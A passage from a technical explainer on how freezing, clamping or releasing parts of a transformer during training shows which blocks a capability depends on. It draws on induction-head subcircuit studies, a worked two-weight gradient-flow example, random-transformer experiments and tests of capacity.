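| None | All | Long plateau, then a rapid improvement |
| Attention to the previous position | All others | About the same |
| All of the first layer's work | Matching and copying the label | Plateau, then an improvement that takes about three-eighths as long |
| Copying the label | The first layer's work and matching | Short plateau, then an improvement that takes about a quarter as long |
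| The first layer's work and copying the label | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The first layer's work and matching | Copying the label | Smooth, with no plateau |

The researchers identified three subcircuits from these results. One copies information about the previous character, another matches the final character to the right label, and the third copies that label to the output. The model learns each of them smoothly when the other two already work. When it has to learn all three together, each is of little use until the others begin to form, which produces the plateau. The experiments also showed that learning to copy the label could delay the whole circuit, although earlier work had largely assumed this step was easy.

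The researchers then used clamping to explain two delays. The full model learned later when there were more distinct characters or more possible labels. With the other subcircuits supplied, more characters slowed the matching step but not the copying step, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. The same method could locate the source of a delay in a freezing experiment. A researcher would supply one step at a time in both the frozen and control runs and see which step, once supplied, closes the gap between them.

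In one side experiment, the researchers took the first layer from a fully trained model, froze its weights and trained a new second layer. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random initialization than when they came from different ones. Each trained first layer computed what was needed, but the second layer had to learn where in the residual stream to find the results. A frozen block can therefore cause a delay even if it already computes what the task requires. For this reason, the researchers clamped activations instead of fixing weights in their main experiments.

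### When one strategy helps another

A block may also speed up a capability because a different strategy has already trained that block. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, kept the two-layer design but gave each of 12,800 kinds of character a permanent label. The model could now solve a problem either by looking up the label beside the matching character in the prompt, as before, or by remembering the character's permanent label and picking it out from the two labels in the prompt. The look-up strategy appeared first, then faded as the memory strategy took over.

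The two strategies share the second layer, whose heads find the right label and copy it to the output. They compete for the first layer, whose heads attend to the previous position in the look-up strategy but to their own position in the memory strategy. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

In one experiment, researchers changed the labels at random between problems so that only the look-up strategy could work, and the model remained stuck on a long plateau. They then replaced its second layer and output weights with those of a model that had ended up using the memory strategy, froze them, and trained the rest. The new model quickly learned to look up labels. Here, freezing weights from a model that used a different strategy made the capability arrive sooner.

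The donor model had used the look-up strategy earlier in its training, which might have left useful traces in its second layer. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained another donor on problems that only the memory strategy could solve. Second layers taken from this donor after 9.8 million to 31.5 million training sequences still made look-up possible. Those taken earlier or later did not, probably because the earlier ones had learned too little and the later ones had become too specialised. The effect of freezing the second layer therefore depended on how long it had been trained.

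This complicates the search for prerequisites, because if freezing the second layer delays look-up, the freeze may have prevented the memory strategy from building the part the two strategies share. Singh and colleagues did not run that freeze. A researcher could test this explanation by timing both strategies, then repeating the freeze on data that allows only look-up. If the explanation is right, the delay should be smaller on that data, because the memory strategy can't speed up look-up in the control run.

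The memory strategy can develop without look-up, even though look-up normally appears first. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous position throughout training, look-up never appeared, but the memory strategy developed almost as usual.

In the main run, first-layer heads 1, 4 and 7 did the looking back. Removing them from checkpoints near the peak of the look-up strategy reduced its accuracy to chance. But when the researchers retrained the model from the same initial weights with these heads removed from the start, look-up emerged only slightly later, so other parts of the network must have learned to do what the heads had done. The trained model's dependence on these heads therefore did not mean that they were necessary for learning look-up.

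### Calculating a delay in a two-weight network

A network with two weights is small enough to calculate the delay exactly. Let its output be p = w₁w₂, its target 1 and its loss half the squared error:

L = ½(1 − w₁w₂)²

To avoid counting separate steps, assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time then corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Each weight changes at the rate

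dw₁/dt = (1 − p)w₂

dw₂/dt = (1 − p)w₁

Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight. By the product rule, the output changes at the rate

dp/dt = (1 − p)(w₂² + w₁²)

where the w₂² term comes from the movement of w₁ and the w₁² term from the movement of w₂.

Both weights start at 0.1, so the output starts at 0.01. If neither is frozen, they remain equal, so w₁² + w₂² = 2p and

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

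This is logistic growth, in which ln[p/(1 − p)] rises by 2 per unit of time. It starts at ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 and has to reach ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the output to be 0.95. The time required is

t = (2.94 + 4.60)/2 ≈ 3.8

Now freeze w₁ at a value c. The w₂² term disappears because w₁ no longer moves, which leaves

dp/dt = c²(1 − p)

The remaining error, 1 − p, shrinks exponentially at the rate c². If the output is p₀ when the freeze starts, it reaches 0.95 after a further time of

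t = ln[(1 − p₀)/0.05]/c²

With c = 0.1 and p₀ = 0.01, this is ln(19.8)/0.01 ≈ 299. The frozen run takes about 79 times as long as the control because the small w₁ keeps the gradient for w₂ small throughout. w₂ also has to grow to 9.5, whereas both weights in the control need to reach only 0.97.

The same equations give the other cases:

| Freeze | Time to reach 0.95 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | none |
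| w₁ at 0.1, from the start | 299 | 295 |
| w₂ at 0.1, from the start | 299 | 295 |
| Either weight, once it has reached 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| w₁ at 0.1, released at time 10 | 11.7 | 7.9 |
| w₁ at 0.1, released at time 50 | 50.2 | 46.4 |
| w₁ at 0, from the start | never | unlimited |

Freezing w₂ causes the same delay as freezing w₁ because the two weights have identical roles. A researcher who froze only w₁ would see an enormous delay and might wrongly conclude that the capability depends especially on that weight.

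In the late-learning network, w₁ is still 0.1 and w₂ is 9.5. The rest of the network has adapted to the frozen weight and still depends on it, because setting w₁ to zero reduces the output to zero.

The delay depends more on the value at which a weight is frozen than on the freezing itself. In normal training, both weights reach 0.9 at time 3.0, when the output is 0.81. Without a freeze, the output takes another 0.7 units of time to reach 0.95. If one weight is frozen at that point, the output takes ln(0.19/0.05)/0.81 ≈ 1.6 units, a delay of only 0.9 units.

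A frozen weight can even speed up learning, as the transplanted layers did in the look-up experiment. Suppose w₁ reached 0.9 on another task, and a researcher freezes it there before w₂ starts learning from 0.1. The output begins at 0.09 and reaches 0.95 in ln(0.91/0.05)/0.81 ≈ 3.6 units of time, slightly faster than if both weights were trained from 0.1.

If w₁ is frozen at 0, the output and the gradient for w₂ are both 0 whatever the value of w₂, so neither weight changes. If w₁ started at 0 but could change, the network would learn, because w₂ = 0.1 gives w₁ a nonzero gradient.

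With a temporary freeze, most of the learning happens after the release, but some progress that barely shows in the output happens before it. When the freeze ends at time 10, the output is still only 0.10, but w₂ has grown from 0.1 to 1.04. The larger w₂ makes w₁ learn quickly after the release, so the network needs only 1.7 more units of time, instead of the 3.8 it needs without a freeze. The delay is therefore 7.9 units, a little less than the length of the freeze. Extending the freeze by 40 units, from 10 to 50, adds 38.5 units of delay, close to the one-for-one increase expected if all learning started at the release.

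The permanent freeze also shows how a training budget can turn a delay into an apparent failure. At time 100, the output is

1 − 0.99e⁻¹ ≈ 0.64

so a researcher who stopped there would record that the network never reached 0.95. The budget would have seemed generous, at 26 times the control run's acquisition time. Only the output's continuing rise would suggest that the network was still learning.

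A third weight would make the plateau longer. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* analyses a similar model with three factors. Moving all the factors a small distance ε away from zero improves the loss by an amount proportional to ε³, compared with ε² for two factors. With three weights starting at 0.1, the unfrozen network would take about 10.2 units of time to reach 0.95.

The two-weight network has only one path from input to output, so no other part can take over from a frozen weight. It learns only one thing, so we can't use it to distinguish a general slowdown from a specific one, and it has no separate prerequisite skill. It also has no random variation, and real runs would not give identical delays for w₁ and w₂.

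The optimiser would also change the numbers. Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size, so each weight moves roughly the same distance per step. In the control run, each weight would travel 0.87, from 0.1 to 0.97. With w₁ frozen, w₂ would have to travel 9.4, from 0.1 to 9.5. The frozen run would take about 11 times as long as the control, instead of 79 times.

Weight decay could prevent success altogether. Adding a pull towards zero of 0.001 times each weight barely affects the control run, whose output settles at 0.999. With w₁ frozen at 0.1, however, the growth of w₂ stops when

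0.1(1 − p) = 0.001w₂

Since w₂ = 10p, the output settles at 0.1/0.11 ≈ 0.91 and never reaches 0.95, however long the training lasts.

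## What it means when the capability never arrives

Suppose a researcher freezes layer 3 of the addition model at step 2,000 in ten runs and trains each for 200,000 steps. None of them learns three-digit sums, while all ten control runs learn them by about step 20,000. The model may be unable to learn these sums without further change in layer 3. A delay would be weaker evidence about the layer, because a model that learns late still learns with the layer frozen.

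A model may fail to learn addition while layer 3 is frozen even if layer 3 is not where it would normally store addition. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embedding and output layers of some two-layer transformers and froze everything in between at its random starting values. With 1,024 numbers per token, these models scored 100% both on adding ten-digit numbers and on looking up a value given earlier in the prompt. With the embedding frozen too, so that only the output layer could learn, accuracy fell to 27.3% on addition and 17.7% on look-up.

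The embedding therefore had to change. But an embedding handles each token separately, so it cannot add two numbers or search a prompt. The untrained random layers did both, and the embedding only had to encode the tokens in a form those layers could use.

### Slow runs and unreliable controls

If training is too short, a capability that is only delayed can seem never to arrive, as happened in the two-weight network. The first check is therefore to continue the failed runs at a constant learning rate. Stopping each run when its score stalls can cause the same error, because many capabilities appear only after a plateau.

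The learning rate may also need retuning. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that freezing the embedding made training unstable and shifted the best learning rate under μP, a scheme meant to keep one learning rate suitable for models of any width. Under the standard scheme, training was unstable only in narrow models. A failed run is therefore worth repeating at a few other learning rates and, if possible, in a wider model.

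The control runs need checking too, because a frozen run's failure is informative only if the same model learns the task with everything trainable. Zhong and Andreas also tried models with only 16 numbers per token. On modular addition, these scored 1.3% with the middle layers frozen and 97.2% with everything trainable, so freezing clearly mattered. On look-up, they scored 7.5% and 12.0%, so the narrow model failed either way. Billa's smallest model never learned the hardest multiplication problems even with nothing frozen, so if it also failed them with a block frozen, we would learn nothing about that block.

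With ten pairs of runs, the strength of the evidence depends on how many controls succeed. If all ten controls learn and no frozen run does, the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.002. If only three controls learn and no frozen run does, only three pairs differ in outcome, and the p-value is 0.25. The low success rate in the Alchemy study is therefore a problem.

### Freezing parts at their random starting values

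Several studies have frozen parts of a transformer before training began. Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, did this with a Turkish-to-English translation model of 213 million weights. With nothing frozen, the model scored 24.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. It scored 22.6 with the embeddings frozen, 22.3 with all the attention parts frozen, 23.2 with all the feed-forward parts frozen, and 4.4 with both the attention and feed-forward parts frozen.

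That last run had only 36 million trainable weights, 17% of its total, but their position evidently mattered more than their number. Bogoychev also built a version with much narrower attention parts and trained only those, about 9 million weights, and the model still scored 17.0. However, Bogoychev stopped runs when their scores stalled. The failed run lasted 25 epochs and the successful one 196, so the failed run may have stopped on a plateau.

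The size of the model also changed the results. In the large model, training the attention parts alone gave 21.5, and training the feed-forward parts alone gave 20.8. In a version with 18 million weights, the same two experiments gave 5.1 and 7.8. When only the feed-forward parts were narrowed, freezing attention hurt performance more than freezing the feed-forward parts did. Narrowing only the attention parts reversed that order. A researcher who had tested just one of these versions could have identified the wrong part as essential.

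*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* shows how much depends on the task. It compares a fully trainable transformer with three restricted ones:

- **Frozen-QK** has random, frozen query and key weights, but its attention pattern can still respond to the input.
- **MixiT** has a fixed random attention pattern, so each position always mixes the same positions in the same proportions. This is closer to clamping than to freezing.
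- **Frozen-MLP** has random, frozen feed-forward weights.

| Task | Nothing frozen | Frozen-QK | MixiT | Frozen-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit addition | 98.58% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% | – |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% | – |
| Looking up a value in the prompt | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% | 100% |
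| Several look-ups in a row | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% | 99.89% |
| Memorising random pairs, small model | 100% | 69% | 67% | 19% |
| Memorising random pairs, larger model | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (loss, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 | – |

A model with a fixed attention pattern can learn the first four tasks but not look-up. Look-up prompts contain up to 30 keys, each followed by a value. Picking one of the values at random would be right about 13% of the time, and MixiT did no better. The model has to attend to different positions depending on which key it needs, which a fixed pattern cannot do. Predicting text also benefits from attention that responds to the input, although Frozen-QK came fairly close to the full model.

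Freezing the feed-forward weights barely harmed look-up but severely reduced memorisation. Zhong and Andreas found a similar weakness when they trained only the embedding and output layers. Their random transformers memorised 4.5% of arbitrary pairs, while fully trained ones memorised 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trainable weights did only about as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million.

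They attribute the contrast to the number of dimensions each task needs. Training the embedding steers the activations into a small subspace in which the random layers already compute something useful. A small subspace is enough for addition, but memorisation and language need a larger one. In support, they trained random transformers to imitate other small transformers, and the error rose sharply as the width of the imitated model increased from 12 to 32.

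### Frozen values that destroy information

A model with a frozen block may fail to learn a task because the block's particular values are harmful. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* repeated the addition test on transformers in which only the embedding and output layer were trained. Accuracy was 100% with two layers, 23.53% with eight and 22.88% with 16. The two-layer model shows that addition does not require training the layers in between, though a researcher who had tried only the eight-layer model might have concluded that it does.

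The paper attributes the failure to rank collapse, in which the activations for different tokens grow more alike as they pass through random layers. Their average covariance rose from 0.002 in a two-layer model to 0.054 in a 32-layer one. In MixiT, whose random attention is scaled to prevent the collapse, it stayed below 0.003 at every depth from two to 32 layers, and addition accuracy was 100% at all three depths tested. But MixiT's feed-forward parts were also trained, so the scaling may not fully explain its success.

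A single frozen layer is less likely to destroy information, since the residual stream carries a copy around it. A researcher can check this by comparing how distinct the activations for different inputs are before and after the block. They can also measure the size of the gradients reaching earlier blocks to see whether the frozen block interferes with their learning, as the weight frozen at zero did in the two-weight network.

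A more direct check is to freeze the block at other values. If the original values were random, the researcher can repeat the run with new random draws. For the addition model, the researcher can freeze layer 3 at later checkpoints, such as steps 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000. If the model learns three-digit sums after a freeze at step 8,000 but not after one at step 4,000, the necessary change in layer 3 probably happened between those steps. The researcher can also copy layer 3 from step 8,000 into the checkpoint from step 2,000 and freeze it there. If the model then learns the sums, the original freeze prevented learning because of the layer's values, and the layer does not have to keep changing while the others learn. If the model still doesn't learn them, the result is harder to interpret, because the copied layer may not match its neighbours.

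Freezing a block at random values tests whether it has to learn anything at all, while freezing it at half-trained values tests whether it has to learn anything more. The capability may fail to appear with the random freeze but appear with the half-trained one, because the block learned its part before it was frozen.

Freezing a partly trained block can also do more harm than freezing a random one. When a block is frozen at its random initial weights, the other blocks adapt to it throughout training. A half-trained block may already have specialised in something unhelpful, and its neighbours may rely on it continuing to change. The success of Frozen-QK on look-up therefore does not conflict with the failures that Saha and colleagues saw after freezing whole, partly trained layers.

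### Too little capacity left to learn

If a freeze leaves too little trainable capacity, the model will usually do badly even on its training data. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), for example, froze most of GPT-2 and trained the rest to classify small images presented one pixel at a time. Accuracy was 38.5% on the training images and 38.6% on new ones, while a fully trained three-layer transformer scored 70% on the training images and 42% on new ones. The mostly frozen model generalised well but could not fit the data, and the paper reports that increasing the model's capacity helped.

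The memorisation results above give a rough estimate of how much capacity matters. Frozen-MLP had half as many trainable weights as the full model. If each had stored as much as a weight in the full model, Frozen-MLP would have memorised about 50% of the pairs, but it memorised only 19%. Losing half the trainable weights therefore explains only part of the failure. For Frozen-QK, the shortfall disappeared in a larger model with better-tuned settings.

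A model may also contain the relevant information but lack the capacity to use it. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested whether small language models had learned to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. One test froze all the token embeddings except that of a single special token. The two larger models showed a significant benefit from pretraining, but the two smaller ones did not, even though probes on individual layers found relevant information in them too. The paper attributes the smaller models' failure to having to pass everything about the task through one trainable token.

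Longer training does not always overcome a lack of capacity. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, some much rarer than others. Narrow networks did not learn the rare tasks, and training up to ten times longer did not improve the loss, even though these networks could have learned any of the tasks individually. Each task consisted of several features, and

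usefulness of a feature = (frequency of its task) × (its contribution to the answer)

A network of width N ends up with the N most useful features. Huang and colleagues found that a narrow network learns a little whenever it trains on a rare task, but updates from common tasks overwrite it. In a simplified case with one neuron, the share of that learning left after G steps on the common task is about e^(−2ηG). At a learning rate η of 0.001, that is 14% after 1,000 steps.

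A similar pattern appeared in language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, trained on up to 210 billion tokens with artificial tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. Models also learned less when the same number of examples came in widely separated batches, which fits the explanation that they forget between batches.

Huang and colleagues did not freeze any blocks, so it is only an inference that a freeze could cause the same kind of failure by leaving fewer units free to adapt. As an example, suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and has three features, which contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.2. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has one feature, which contributes 1. The four features have these values:

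| Share of the rare task | Common features | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90, 0.45, 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.80, 0.40, 0.16 | 0.20 |

A network with four adaptable units learns both the common features and the rare task. If a freeze fixes one unit at a useless value, the other three learn the common features, and the network never learns the rare task, however long training lasts. Doubling the rare task's share of training makes its feature more useful than the least useful common feature, so the network learns it even with the unit still frozen. The freeze would do no harm if the frozen unit already held a useful feature.

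In the addition model, a researcher could test whether the frozen run lacked trainable capacity by changing both the frozen and control runs, either adding more three-digit sums to the training data or widening layer 2 by as many weights as layer 3 contains. If the frozen run then learns the sums, a lack of capacity probably caused the original failure. Accuracy that rises just after a batch rich in three-digit sums and falls before the next one would also suggest this cause. If capacity is the problem, freezing any other layer of the same size should have a similar effect, and the rarest skills should disappear first.

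### A passage that many computations share

Layer 3 may be necessary because many skills depend on information that passes through it. For example, it might learn to carry information about the digits to the position where the model writes its answer. If a researcher freezes the layer before it learns this, addition, sorting and copying may all fail. Layer 3 would then have to change for the model to learn addition, but the change wouldn't be specific to addition. To test this, the researcher can measure the other skills, then supply the missing information in the frozen run and see whether addition and the other skills all recover.

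A pathway that several skills share can still look specific to one of them, because some tasks depend on it less than others. Frozen-QK scored 97% on look-up although its query and key weights were never trained, so the ability to look things up is not stored in learned query and key weights. MixiT's results alone might suggest that it is, because MixiT lost look-up and kept addition.

### Releasing the block

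If freezing layer 3 is what prevents the capability, releasing the layer should allow it to appear. A researcher can take a failed run at step 100,000 and continue it in three ways, with the same data and learning rate:

1. Keep layer 3 frozen.
2. Release layer 3.
3. Release layer 3 and freeze layer 2 instead.

If three-digit addition appears soon after the release in the second run and stays absent in the first, the freeze was preventing it. But the second run also has more trainable weights. The third run has the same number of trainable weights as before the release, so if it learns addition too, the extra weights cannot be the reason. If the second run learns addition and the third does not, layer 2 may still have needed to change.

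A missing capability can appear after a block is unfrozen only if the training data still teach it. When Touchent and de la Clergerie unfroze the low layers of their French model, the benefit of the detour through next-word training still did not appear, but that training had already ended. The capability can also fail to appear because the other blocks became less able to learn during the freeze.

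The strongest evidence that learning addition depends on layer 3 would combine several results. In at least ten seeds, the control would learn addition and the run with layer 3 frozen would not, even with ten times the control's training time and several learning rates. Unfreezing layer 3 would let the model learn addition, even if layer 2 were frozen instead. Freezing other layers of the same size at the same step would not prevent the model from learning addition, and freezing layer 3 would leave other skills largely intact.

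Neither of the closest studies has all of this evidence. Saha and colleagues found runs that never learned, but they did not unfreeze the layers afterward. Touchent and de la Clergerie compared two similar groups of layers, but tested only whether a gain of a few points survived. A study with all of the evidence would show that, from that checkpoint and under those training conditions, learning the capability requires a change in layer 3 that the other layers do not replace.
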